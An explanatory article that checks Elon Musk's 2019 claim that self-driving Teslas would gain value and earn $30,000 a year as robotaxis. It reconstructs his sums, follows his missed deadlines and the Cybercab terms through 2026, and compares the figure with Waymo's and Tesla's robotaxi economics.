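# Elon Musk's 2019 claim that self-driving Teslas would gain value and earn $30,000 a year

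## What Musk said in April 2019 and how he reached $30,000

On 22 April 2019 Elon Musk, chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla, told investors that the company's cars would drive themselves within about a year and that each could then earn roughly $30,000 a year as a driverless taxi. He said it was "financially insane" to buy any other make. Ten days earlier he had said in a podcast interview that a new Tesla was an appreciating asset, meaning one that gains value. Almost every car instead loses value as it ages.

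The investor event, Autonomy Day, took place at Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto, California. Tesla (2019) had announced it on 3 April, originally for the 19th, with test drives and talks by Musk and three executives who ran the self-driving work. According to GuruFocus' *Tesla Inc to Host Autonomy Investor Day Transcript* (2019), Martin Viecha of Tesla's investor relations team opened by saying that outsiders' view of the company lagged furthest behind what Viecha saw inside it on autonomous driving. The event came two days before Tesla reported a large quarterly loss and about a week before it raised new capital, according to RenewEconomy's *Musk's radical rethink of electric transport*. When asked what the self-driving work cost, Musk replied that it was "basically our entire expense structure", according to Transport Topics' *CEO Elon Musk Makes Self-Driving Technology Tesla's Costly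 New Calling*.

### The software and the proposed network

Tesla already sold an option called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which cost $5,000 with a new car and $7,000 after delivery, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year*. The option was driver assistance, so a person was still responsible for watching the road. The car could change lanes, take highway interchanges and exits, and park, Gizmodo reported. Tesla promised to add responses to traffic lights and stop signs later that year. The name described the unsupervised driving that Tesla expected from future software, in which nobody in the car is responsible for watching the road.

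Tesla had started fitting a new self-driving computer of its own design, now known as Hardware 3, to the Model S and X about a month before the event and to the cheaper Model 3 about ten days before. New Atlas quoted Musk as telling the audience that every Tesla then in production had "everything necessary for full self driving", and he said that only the software still had to improve. A software download would therefore turn a car that someone already owned into a robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver.

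Musk had proposed the Tesla Network, a ride-hailing service based on this idea, in 2016. At Autonomy Day he described it as a mixture of Uber and Airbnb. Owners would add their cars to the service or withdraw them through a phone app, and Tesla would keep 25% to 30% of the revenue. Tesla would supply its own cars where too few owners took part, and it had already barred customers who leased a Model 3 from buying the car when the lease ended.

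### Three claims and the dates on them

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk* episode of 12 April, Musk told Tesla buyers that "you are buying an appreciating asset", because the hardware was in place and the software would keep getting better. He also said an autonomous car was worth five to ten times as much as an ordinary one. Electrek's *Tesla vehicles are now 'appreciating assets' due to self-driving capability* (2019) questioned the claim the same day, since few cars had gained value in the past and Tesla meant to build millions. The article saw only one way for the cars to appreciate, which was to earn revenue on the Tesla Network, so the claim about appreciation depends on the claim about earnings. BNN Bloomberg's *Musk stands by his 'really dumb' Tesla appreciation claim* (2019) reported in July that Musk still held this view, but he now said Tesla would be unable to keep up with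 demand once the cars were capable of complete autonomy. He had not attached that condition on the podcast, where he said only "if you buy a Tesla today".

Musk's second claim was that a Model 3 working as a robotaxi would make a gross profit of $30,000 a year, meaning fares minus the direct cost of running the car. Third, he advised shoppers to buy a Tesla. He argued that only a Tesla had the necessary hardware, so "it's financially insane to buy anything other than a Tesla", and that within three years owning another car would be like owning a horse.

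Musk said Tesla would have software with every needed feature by the end of 2019, though a driver would still have to supervise it. Around the second quarter of 2020, Tesla would consider it reliable enough that nobody in the car would need to pay attention. He said regulators in at least some places would agree by the end of 2020, and that the first robotaxis "with no-one in them" would run that year.

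Musk also said that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". He separately predicted that day that Tesla would have over a million cars with the full self-driving computer a year later, which was an ordinary production forecast for a company building cars at Tesla's rate. For those cars to be robotaxis, every one of them would also need working unsupervised software and permission to carry passengers, and Musk was predicting approval only "at least somewhere" by then.

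### Rebuilding the sum

Teslarati's *Tesla outlines plan for 'Robotaxi' ride-sharing service* reported most of the inputs. Tesla estimated that a robotaxi would cost 18 cents or less a mile to run, compared with $2 to $3 a mile for ride-hailing. Tesla also estimated that the car would make a gross profit of 65 cents a mile and drive 90,000 miles a year, half of them without a paying passenger.

Multiplying 90,000 miles by 65 cents gives $58,500, almost twice the $30,000 Musk announced. His figure works only if the 65 cents applies to paid miles alone. If half the miles are paid, 45,000 miles at 65 cents each gives $29,250, or about $30,000.

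The fare follows from the same reading. The car drives one empty mile for every paid mile, so it spends 36 cents on running costs to earn one mile's fare. A fare of $1 leaves 64 cents, within a cent of Tesla's figure. Musk's $30,000 therefore amounted to a forecast that Tesla would charge about $1 a mile, a third to a half of what he said ride-hailing cost, and still keep most of it. Gizmodo took the 18 cents for the price of a ride, but at that price the car would lose money on every trip. Profit is sensitive to the share of empty miles, which cost as much as paid ones and bring in nothing. At a $1 fare and 90,000 miles a year, a car clears $28,800 if 50% of its miles are empty and $19,800 if 60% are.

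Musk said that a privately owned car is in use for 10 to 12 hours a week and that an autonomous one might manage 55 to 60, "maybe a bit longer", so he expected its usefulness to rise fivefold. To cover 90,000 miles a year in 55 to 60 hours a week, a car would have to average 29 to 31 miles an hour, including stops to pick people up. That is fast for a city taxi, and Musk expected most of the business to be in cities. Elsewhere in the presentation, explaining why the computer's power consumption mattered, he used 12 miles an hour as an example of city driving. At that speed, covering 90,000 miles a year would take 144 of the 168 hours in each week. The example was not a forecast of robotaxi speeds, but it does suggest that a car earning $30,000 a year would have to run for far longer each day than its owner works.

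Tesla's slides forecast a gross profit of $330,000 per car over 11 years, The Drive's *Tesla Network Promises One Million Robotaxis on the Road by 2020* reported. At 90,000 miles a year, the car would have to last 990,000 miles to earn that much. Musk said that Tesla had designed and tested the motors and gearing for a million miles. CleanTechnica's notes from the day, *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019), quoted him as saying that the existing battery pack would last 300,000 to 500,000 miles and that a million-mile pack would "probably" go into production in 2020. The people he was urging to buy a Tesla that week would have got the existing pack. At robotaxi mileage, it would last roughly 3.3 to 5.6 years, and the car would have made about $100,000 to $167,000 before it needed another.

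Musk also put a value on the whole car. Electrek's *Tesla unveils 'Robotaxi' plan for self-driving ride-sharing network next year* gave it as about $200,000 for a fully autonomous Tesla in the network, and Musk repeated the number to investors on a call in early May, this time as a net present value. Present value is what a stream of future income is worth today, after a discount for having to wait. With a discount rate of 10% a year, $30,000 a year for 11 years comes to

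$30,000 × (1 − 1.10⁻¹¹) ÷ 0.10 ≈ $195,000.

A rate of 9% gives about $204,000, so any ordinary rate in that range gives roughly Musk's number. The $200,000 is therefore derived from the $30,000 and adds no evidence for it. The idea that the car is worth five times its price also comes from comparing the $200,000 with what it cost Tesla to build a Model 3 as a robotaxi, which Musk put at less than $38,000.

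Gizmodo's Australian edition reported that week that each Tesla would be worth at least $280,875. Someone seems to have converted the $200,000 into Australian dollars, but not the article's cents-per-mile figures, so this is almost certainly not a separate estimate. The implied exchange rate is 1.40 Australian dollars to the US dollar, close to the rate of about 1.42 that RenewEconomy used a few weeks later.

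### Whose money it was

Much of the coverage presented the $30,000 as what an owner would make. Reisinger (2019), in Fortune's *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event*, read it as the total for owner and Tesla together, which would leave the owner $21,000 after a 30% commission. That reading fits the arithmetic, since a round $1 fare produces Tesla's 65 cents only before any commission is deducted.

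Even $21,000 may be too high, because Reisinger took the 30% from gross profit, while Musk spoke of a share of revenue, which is larger. At $1 a mile, 45,000 paid miles bring in $45,000, so a commission of 25% to 30% is $11,250 to $13,500. An owner who also pays all the running costs keeps roughly $16,000 to $18,000. Reisinger noted that Musk did not specify whether the forecast assumed that owners lent their cars out full-time or part-time, but 90,000 miles a year can hardly be part-time use.

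### Hedges and first reactions

Musk acknowledged that he would not have approval in every jurisdiction and that it was fair to criticize him as "not always on time". He had already missed two predictions about self-driving. According to the timeline in Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, he predicted in June 2015 that full self-driving would arrive within three years, and that December he told Fortune to expect "complete autonomy in approximately two years".

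The reporter Nick Bunkley tweeted that Musk, on where some of the earnings figures came from, said, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there." The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) reprinted the tweet, which does not identify the numbers. They cannot all have been random, because the mileage, the margin, the lifetime and the totals agree with one another to within a few per cent. The random ones were more likely the fare and the share of empty miles, which affect the earnings estimate most and which nobody at Tesla could have measured in 2019, with no robotaxi in service.

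Tesla's shares fell 3.9% that day. Electrek's writer liked the plan and felt "a lot better" about having paid for FSD, but was still on the "I'll believe it when I see it" side. Morgan Stanley analysts thought Tesla's technology was at least comparable to that of many rivals, at between a hundredth and a two-hundredth of the cost. A few days later, CleanTechnica's *Do Used Tesla Model S Buyers Believe Elon Musk About Teslas Appreciating?* (2019) suggested that used-car prices might change once people took in the idea of a car that earns money. It added that other makes would probably drive themselves by then too, which weakens much of its case.

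Most of the doubters criticised the engineering. Raj Rajkumar, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought full autonomy was many years away, and compared having the hardware without the software to having seeds but still needing to plough, plant and harvest. Bryan Reimer of MIT found one of the machine-learning methods presented "unbelievable technologically", but thought it could take decades to learn whether Musk's approach was right. David Friedman of Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, accused Musk of "treating the public like guinea pigs" and thought the presentations had more to do with investors than with safety.

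Fewer people questioned the business, but their objections were just as serious. Jalopnik's *All the Big Claims Elon Musk Made About Tesla's Autonomous Driving Plans* argued that if a million cars became taxis overnight, the supply of rides would far exceed demand, and the cars would jam the dense districts where people hail them. On Tesla's assumptions, those cars would need to sell 45 billion paid miles a year in total. Fares at half the usual price would attract new riders, but the millionth car would earn $30,000 a year only if there were enough riders to fill all those miles.

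The other objection, which Electrek (2019) raised in July, was that Tesla would be foolish to sell a $40,000 car that would produce $330,000, unless it raised the price to six figures. Musk did say that customers had a limited time to buy, so the bargain he described was open only to people who bought early. Even then, the price made sense only if Tesla's forecast was too high or it urgently needed cash.

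Musk's predictions can succeed or fail separately:

| Prediction | Date Musk gave | What would count as its coming true |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the car needs to pay attention | About the second quarter of 2020, with approval somewhere by the end of the year | Tesla lets people in customers' cars stop watching the road, and at least one regulator allows it |
| Tesla runs robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla carries paying passengers in cars without a human driver |
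| Over a million robotaxis are on the road | 2020 | A million Teslas are able and allowed to do this; having the computer is not enough |
| Owners earn money through the Tesla Network | 2020 | Owners enrol their own cars and receive a share of the fares |
| A car makes $30,000 a year | None of its own | Fares less running costs reach about that sum per car, over a full year and across a fleet |
| A Tesla bought in 2019 appreciates | None, beyond the arrival of full autonomy | The car sells for more than its buyer paid, because it can drive itself |
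| Any other car is like a horse | April 2022 | Buyers of other makes end up clearly worse off than Tesla buyers |

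## Whether owners were ever able to earn money from their cars

As of early December 2026, no owner outside Tesla had been reported to have earned a fare from a car that drove itself. Tesla runs a robotaxi service with its own cars and now hopes to admit customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. That would be seven years after the date Musk gave at Autonomy Day for cars that would need no human supervision.

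### The deadlines

Musk renewed the forecast nearly every year, mostly on earnings calls. A selection:

| When | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Nobody in the car needs to pay attention | Second quarter of 2020 |
| January 2021 | Teslas drive themselves more reliably than a person | 2021 |
| January 2022 | Full self-driving is safer than a person | 2022 |
| April 2023 | Tesla achieves full self-driving | 2023 |
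| October 2024 | Model 3 and Model Y drive unsupervised in Texas and California | 2025 |
| January 2025 | Owners add their cars to Tesla's fleet | "Probably" 2026 |
| July 2025 | Owners add their cars to Tesla's fleet | 2026 |
| October 2026 | Customers' cars drive unsupervised, inside Tesla's robotaxi zones | Second quarter of 2027 |

These forecasts never put unsupervised driving more than about fifteen months away, so owners can learn little from a new date alone. In January 2025 Musk said he hoped people would add their cars to the fleet while they were on holiday, once Tesla had made sure that a car came to the right spot and that the billing worked (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla paid robotaxi service launching in Austin in June*). Those are problems of running a taxi business, but Tesla also had no driverless service anywhere at the time, and its customers still had to supervise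 the software. That July Musk again told investors to expect owners' cars in the network the following year (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn’t directly own*).

Shareholders asked about customers' cars again before the earnings call of 21 October 2026. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, answered "middle of next year" rather than the "end of next year" that Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, described as standard. But his answer covered only cars that owners add to a fleet managed by Tesla. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) pointed out that these cars would drive unsupervised only where Tesla's robotaxis already operate. A commuter outside those zones would still have to watch the road.

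The first customer cars to join the Robotaxi fleet would be Model Ys, Tesla's compact SUV, running V15, an upcoming version of FSD. Tesla had not yet given details of earnings or insurance, according to Mehrotra (2026) in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*. Owners therefore knew less about the earnings terms in October 2026 than in April 2019, when Musk named a commission of 25% to 30%.

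### The service that Tesla built

In January 2025 Musk promised "unsupervised, no one in the car" driving in Austin, Texas, that June. Tesla opened a paid service there on 22 June for invited passengers in Model Ys, but an employee sat in the front passenger seat of each car as a safety monitor, watching the road and able to stop the car. Tesla was therefore still paying someone to sit in every taxi, the cost that a robotaxi is supposed to remove.

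The Austin fleet was still supervised in October 2025, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Musk expected large parts of the city to have no safety drivers by the end of that year. On 22 January 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in some Austin cars with no employee inside. The data in Tesla's safety report start on the same day, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Musk's prediction of robotaxis "with no-one in them" can count as fulfilled no earlier than that date, a little over five years after the end of 2020.

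By November 2026 Tesla listed eight cities where its taxis ran without a safety driver. They were Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Potter noted in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* that the cars cover only parts of these cities. Lambert wrote in October that the service kept to low-speed routes and largely stayed off highways. The list leaves out the San Francisco Bay Area, where every Tesla taxi still has a safety driver. Lambert blamed this on Tesla's unwillingness to release the data that California requires from companies testing more autonomous systems.

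The Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, joined the Austin service on 3 September 2026 (Potter, *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*). It has since reached Dallas, and Tesla plans to add Miami in December. According to Klender (2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*), Model Ys still made up most of the fleet in mid-November.

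Tesla owns these cars. Lars Moravy, its vice president of engineering, said in October that every Cybercab off the production line was going into the company's internal fleet. Tesla has set a 2027 target for the first customer-owned Model Ys to enter service, which implies that customers own none of those in service now.

Musk added on the same call that Tesla would keep the "vast majority" of Cybercabs. Hogan, in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*, considered this different from the vision of a car that pays for itself, but more sensible. Somebody has to charge, clean and maintain a robotaxi and send it where the passengers are, which is easier with a fleet of dedicated taxis. In 2019 Musk had planned to use company cars where too few owners took part, but so far the whole service consists of company cars.

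### Why a car from 2019 could not join

The software in a 2019 Tesla still needs a driver, and the car's computer has proved too weak for unsupervised driving.

FSD in customers' cars is still a "level 2" system on the industry's automation scale. As Dow noted, unsupervised driving starts at level 4, because even level 3 needs someone ready to take over. Tesla now has 1.7 million paying FSD users worldwide, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). That is more than the million robotaxis Musk predicted for 2020, so the number of cars is not the obstacle.

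On 29 January 2025, on the earnings call where he promised driverless rides in Austin, Musk conceded that Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computers of customers who had bought FSD. He said this would be painful and difficult. Three months earlier, he had said that Hardware 3 might not be good enough. By January 2025, Tesla had been fitting a more powerful computer to new cars for about two years, and its driving software now relied on larger neural networks, which need more memory and processing power.

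The January promise covered only people who had paid for FSD, so it excluded anyone who bought a Model 3 in 2019 as an "appreciating asset" but left the $5,000 option for later. Tesla has also run temporary offers that let owners move FSD to a new Tesla, which saves them from paying for the software twice but requires them to buy another car. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla skipped a question about Hardware 3 upgrades on its October 2026 call, although it was one of the five most popular among shareholders.

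Even with a new computer, a car from 2019 would not be among the first to join. Tesla delivered the first Model Ys in March 2020, so every Tesla that customers owned on Autonomy Day is a different model. At the December 2026 shareholders' meeting, the company said it expected all its models to be able to join in future, 新浪汽车 reported, but the report gives no date.

Buyers have sued Tesla over the hardware claim, but no court has yet ruled in either of the two main group cases on whether Tesla misled them. In California, federal judge Rita Lin ruled in 2025 that thousands of buyers could sue together. She reasoned that they had probably seen Tesla's statement on its website that cars sold since October 2016 contained the hardware for full self-driving.

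On 16 October 2026, an appeals court reversed the decision to allow class actions, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The three judges held that the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the statement. They did not decide whether it was true, and the case is still pending. Tesla denies the allegations. The decision is still a setback for owners, since few people can afford to sue a carmaker alone over an option that cost several thousand dollars.

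An Australian class action covers self-driving, phantom braking (sudden braking for no visible reason) and battery range. In mid-2026 the parties were still exchanging evidence and had not settled, according to Levine (2025), in *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update*. Taxi income is not the main complaint in either case.

### The Cybercab as a private purchase

On 13 November 2026 Tesla began offering the Cybercab to selected private buyers. Unlike the cars of 2019, the Cybercab is a model Tesla already operates as a robotaxi, so a buyer would not be waiting for the driving software. Whether the buyer can earn money with it depends on the contract.

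The car costs $29,990 before taxes, and Tesla does not refund the $1,000 deposit. The owner must also pay $299 a month for an "Autonomy Subscription", because the car has no steering wheel and is useless unless it drives itself. Potter put the cost over ten years at about $65,600, which is the purchase price plus 119 monthly payments, since the first month is included with the car.

Muller (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab*, reported the other terms of the initial sale agreements. The subscription covers the driving and routine maintenance, including tyres. Owners have to find their own insurance, although Tesla's software does all the driving. It is unclear how Tesla and the owner would divide liability after a crash. The car operates only in areas Tesla approves, and Tesla can change the boundaries of those areas.

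Owners need Tesla's permission to use the car for ride-hailing or deliveries, to sell it, or to give it away. They generally may not lend it unless they ride along, though Tesla can allow exceptions through its app. The penalty for an unauthorized sale or gift is at least $50,000, about two-thirds more than the car's price. Tesla can also disable the car remotely.

The 2019 plan was for owners to use a phone app to make their cars available for paid rides or withdraw them, but under the 2026 agreements Tesla decides whether the cars may be used for paid rides at all. Tesla could still authorize such rides later under the agreements, perhaps on generous terms, but buyers who sign now have no right to offer them.

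In July 2019, Electrek asked why Tesla would sell a $40,000 car that could produce $330,000. A low price makes much more sense under the Cybercab terms, because Tesla keeps control of the taxi income. The resale rule also gives Tesla control over any appreciation, because an owner would need Tesla's consent to sell a Cybercab at a profit.

Cybercab deliveries had not begun by the shareholders' meeting on 3 December, where Musk said that Tesla would sell "a few" that month and more during 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla's staff were moving stuck cars remotely, and the software that would let owners do so was unfinished. The federal road-safety regulator is examining Tesla's certification that the car meets safety standards.

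When an investor at the meeting asked about owning a Cybercab, Musk replied that "the taxi life is a hard life", because passengers sometimes do unpleasant things in the cars. As he had in 2019, he suggested a network that owners could join and leave and compared it to Uber and Airbnb, but he gave no starting date.

Commercial buyers may be able to earn money from self-driving Teslas before ordinary owners can. On 3 September Tesla started distributing a form for companies that might want to build a robotaxi fleet or provide services for one, such as infrastructure. Dow (2026), in *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales*, called it the first step towards letting anyone outside Tesla make money from FSD, and complained that existing owners were still left out. But the form only invited expressions of interest, and Moravy said seven weeks later that all Cybercabs were still going to Tesla.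 An owner can already drive for Uber with FSD switched on, but has to sit in the car and watch the road, so the money is ordinary driver's pay.

### Late rather than wrong

Musk's defenders can reply that he was right about where the technology was going and wrong only about how long it would take. Their evidence is now stronger than at any time since 2019. Tesla carries passengers without a driver, using the camera-based approach that many engineers doubted. Tesla's own safety report lists no injuries caused by the service between 22 January and 18 October 2026. If customers' Model Ys join the service in 2027, something close to the Tesla Network will exist. Musk also admitted on the day he made the claim that he was "not always on time".

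This reply does justify part of the 2019 wording. Driverless Tesla taxis arrived, and a network that mixes company cars with owners' cars may still follow. The small zones are a weak objection, because Musk initially expected approval only "at least somewhere."

The reply does not defend his statement that every Tesla then in production had "everything necessary for full self driving", because that statement described the cars as they already were and set no deadline. Musk has since withdrawn it as it applies to the computer. His argument for buying only a Tesla also depended on it. In October 2025, nine months after the withdrawal, he still told investors that a software update would turn millions of Teslas already on the road into self-driving cars, according to CapEdge's *TSLA*. This can be true only of cars with a newer computer.

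Free replacement computers could give owners the capable car that Musk described, although it would take a workshop visit instead of a download. To earn money from their cars, owners would still need Tesla to fit the computers, the cars to then work unsupervised, and Tesla to admit them to the network.

His advice to buyers is harder to save, because he told people what would happen "if you buy a Tesla today". A car bought that week will be eight years old in the spring of 2027. Even if it could join then and earn the full $30,000 a year, the delay would have consumed much of its value. Musk's figures came to about $195,000 in present value at a 10% discount rate, for 11 years of work. Starting seven years late cuts that to about $100,000 if the car still has all 11 years of work in it. If the 11 years ran from 2020 regardless, because cars age even when they are not working as taxis, only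 four years of income remain:

$30,000 × (1.10⁻⁸ + 1.10⁻⁹ + 1.10⁻¹⁰ + 1.10⁻¹¹) ≈ $49,000.

The lower figure is a quarter of the original value, before any doubt about whether a robotaxi can make $30,000 a year.

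## Whether the $30,000 figure fits the robotaxis now running

At today's fares, a robotaxi can probably earn the $30,000 a year Musk claimed, and the average Waymo car in California probably earns more. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, provides the most paid driverless rides in the United States. Its cars drive fewer miles than Musk assumed in 2019, but it charges more than four times as much per mile as he assumed. Fares that high depend on robotaxis being scarce, whereas Musk was promising a million of them.

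### What a Waymo car takes in

Robotaxi companies have to report rides and mileage to a California regulator. Between July and September 2026, Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the state and drove 33.3 million miles, 47.9% of them without a rider (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Musk's assumption that half the miles would be empty was therefore about right.

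At the start of September Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month*. For the fare, the best evidence is a survey by Obi, a company that compares ride prices. It simulated more than 94,000 ride requests in the San Francisco area around the end of 2025 and found that Waymo charged $19.69 on average, Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber* reported. With 2,100 cars, and assuming that this fare held across California in 2026, the yearly figures per car are:

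- Miles: 33.3 million ÷ 2,100 × 4 ≈ 63,400
- Rides: 4.08 million ÷ 2,100 × 4 ≈ 7,770, or 21 a day
- Fares: 7,770 × $19.69 ≈ $153,000

The average ride was 4.25 miles, so the fare comes to about $4.63 a mile. The ride count is fairly reliable. An executive quoted in *Tesla and Waymo may both win the robotaxi race* (Schultz, 2026) said Waymo provided about 500,000 paid rides a week with 3,000 cars, or about 24 rides a day per car.

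The fare is less certain. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* estimated Waymo's revenue at $355 million a year in February 2026 and counted about 440,000 weekly rides in its three main cities. That implies about $15.50 a ride, which would lower the yearly fares to $120,000 per car. Alphabet's accounts don't show which estimate is right, because they combine Waymo with other ventures. Hong's (2026) *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* reported that the whole division took in $372 million in the third quarter, well above what either estimate implies for Waymo in a quarter.

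A Waymo robotaxi that takes in $120,000 to $153,000 a year would have $30,000 left if its running costs stayed below $1.42 to $1.94 a mile. Tesla's 2019 estimate was 18 cents a mile, so Waymo could spend seven times that and still match Musk's figure.

The same Alphabet division lost $2.05 billion in the quarter. This does not refute Musk's estimate, because he was forecasting gross profit, which excludes research and head-office costs. Those costs can cause a company to lose a great deal of money even if its cars are profitable.

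The number of rides per car also depends on location. Sacra counts about 250,000 rides a week in San Francisco and about 90,000 in Los Angeles. Dividing those totals by Herger's fleet sizes gives roughly 30 rides a day per car in San Francisco and 14 in Los Angeles. An owner in a quiet suburb could expect even fewer.

### What a Tesla takes in

Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without a driver by the end of September 2026, after the total grew eightfold in a quarter, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. They drove 558,000 miles in the week to 18 October, their best week up to then. Waymo averaged 3.90 million miles a week in the second quarter. Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", but Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, showed that he was reacting to a chart that covered only Austin. The chart compared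 Tesla's best week there, 438,000 miles, with Waymo's spring average of 406,000.

Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla had more than 1,300 robotaxis by early December. Dividing October's annualized mileage by that fleet gives about 22,000 miles per car a year. This estimate is too low because the fleet was smaller in October and some cars still carry safety drivers.

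Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but did not say whether that includes supervised miles. If it includes none, the weekly mileage must have kept growing by about 17%, to about 1.4 million miles a week in late November. That gives an upper estimate of about 57,000 miles per car a year.

Tesla's average fare in San Francisco was $8.17, or $1.99 a kilometre, in the same Obi survey, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). That is $3.20 a mile, over three times the fare in Musk's 2019 calculation, although Axios thought Tesla was probably subsidising the rides. In a later survey, Obi still found that Tesla's fares were about half of Waymo's. The San Francisco cars have safety drivers, so their fares show what passengers will pay but are little guide to profit.

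One Austin passenger paid $20 for a Cybercab ride that should have taken 10 minutes but took 70 because the cars avoid highways (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*). The car earned about $17 an hour on that trip, before costs.

Tesla has not yet completed a full year of driverless operation. In late May 2026 it had only 42 robotaxis registered in Texas, against Waymo's 577, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). Mitchell (2026) noted in *Tesla's Robotaxi Numbers Are Heading the Wrong Way* that its paid mileage had fallen 36% that quarter. Multiplying a good autumn week by 52 therefore gives only a rough annual estimate.

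### What 18 cents a mile leaves out

Tesla's more recent long-run target for the Cybercab is 20 cents a mile, which covers electricity, depreciation, insurance and repairs, according to a broker cited in ifeng's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026). The Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai gave ifeng a longer list of costs, which adds mobile data, parking, remote assistants, and ground staff who charge, clean and inspect the cars. If Tesla's earlier figure of 18 cents had the same scope as its 20 cents, it left out these extra costs and customer support.

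Remote staff alone could make a large difference to what a car earns. Pony.ai had about one remote assistant for every 20 cars in late 2025 and considers one for every 30 technically possible. If an American assistant costs $30 an hour and the cars work 20 hours a day, remote help costs $7,300 to $10,950 per car a year, or 8 to 12 cents a mile at Musk's 90,000 miles. Empty driving adds to the work. Waymo's cars in California needed remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, and Hubbard found that the need rose with miles driven, not with rides.

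According to Pony.ai's accounts, each of its cars in Shenzhen averaged 23 rides and 338 yuan in revenue a day in the month to the end of February 2026, just enough to break even. That is about $17,600 a year at 7 yuan to the dollar, so running the car must cost about as much. Tesla's 2019 estimate of the yearly running cost was $16,200, for a car driving 90,000 miles in a country with much higher wages.

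Pony.ai's cars are about as busy as Waymo's but make no gross profit, because a ride brings in about $2, a tenth of Waymo's fare.

### The 2019 formula with other inputs

Written as a formula, Musk's sum is:

gross profit = miles × [(1 − empty share) × fare − cost per mile].

The table uses assumed running costs of $1.00 a mile for Waymo and $0.50 a mile for Tesla today. The share of miles that Tesla's cars drive without passengers is also an assumption.

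| Case | Miles a year | Empty | Fare per paid mile | Cost per mile | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's 2019 forecast | 90,000 | 50% | $1.00 | $0.18 | $28,800 |
| Waymo in California | 63,400 | 48% | $4.63 | $1.00 | about $89,500 |
| Tesla at its San Francisco fare | 22,000–57,000 | 50% | $3.20 | $0.50 | $24,200–$62,700 |
| Owner's car, part-time, 2019 prices | 30,000 | 60% | $1.00 | $0.18 | $6,600 |
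| Owner's car, part-time, San Francisco fare | 30,000 | 60% | $3.20 | $0.50 | $23,400 |

The part-time car is available for a third as many hours as a full-time taxi, and it does a larger share of its driving without passengers because it has to travel from the owner's home and back. At 2019 prices, the owner would keep $3,000 to $3,600 after Tesla's commission of 25% to 30% of the fares. Even that may be too high, since many owners want their cars at rush hour, when demand for taxis is high. At the San Francisco fare, the owner would keep about $12,000 to $14,000, a significant sum for a car that would otherwise be parked.

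An owner who lent the car only during a three-week holiday would make about $1,700 at the 2019 rate, before the commission.

The fare affects the profit most. Raising it to $3.20 a mile and leaving Musk's other inputs alone lifts the profit from $28,800 to $127,800. Running cost has the next largest effect, and at 50 cents a mile it wipes out the profit on a fare of $1 a mile. Cutting the mileage to Waymo's level lowers the profit to $20,300, and using Waymo's share of empty miles changes the result by less than $2,000.

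Optimistic investors can get well above Musk's $30,000 without assuming that each car drives more miles. ifeng cites a broker's forecast that Cybercab fares will be $1.50 to $2 a mile. With Tesla's target cost of 20 cents a mile and the mileage assumed in 2019, each car would earn $49,500 to $72,000 a year. But that cost target is for the long run, when Tesla would have far more cars on the road, and fares would have to stay that high until then.

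### Why Tesla would sell such a car

Lambert (2026), in *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn’t sell you one*, asked why Tesla would sell the fleets it now offers to businesses if they were so profitable. Electrek had asked the same question about the 2019 cars.

The best argument for selling the cars is that Tesla gets a share of the income without tying up its own capital. On the 2019 figures, if Tesla built a car for $38,000 and kept it, the car would be worth about $157,000 to Tesla after that cost, over 11 years at a 10% discount rate. If Tesla sold the car for $40,000 and took its commission, it would make $75,000 to $90,000. Selling is better only if it puts about twice as many cars on the road.

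That was plausible in 2019, when a million cars would have cost $38 billion to build and Tesla was about to raise money after a large quarterly loss. By September 2026, 苏 reported, Tesla had $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow up to $30 billion more.

Lenders will also finance robotaxis now. Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October, reportedly at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate, according to *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that Waymo will spend part of the money on expanding from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. Assuming a benchmark rate of 4%, interest on a $38,000 car would be about $3,500 a year, which a company would willingly pay if it expected the car to earn $30,000 a year.

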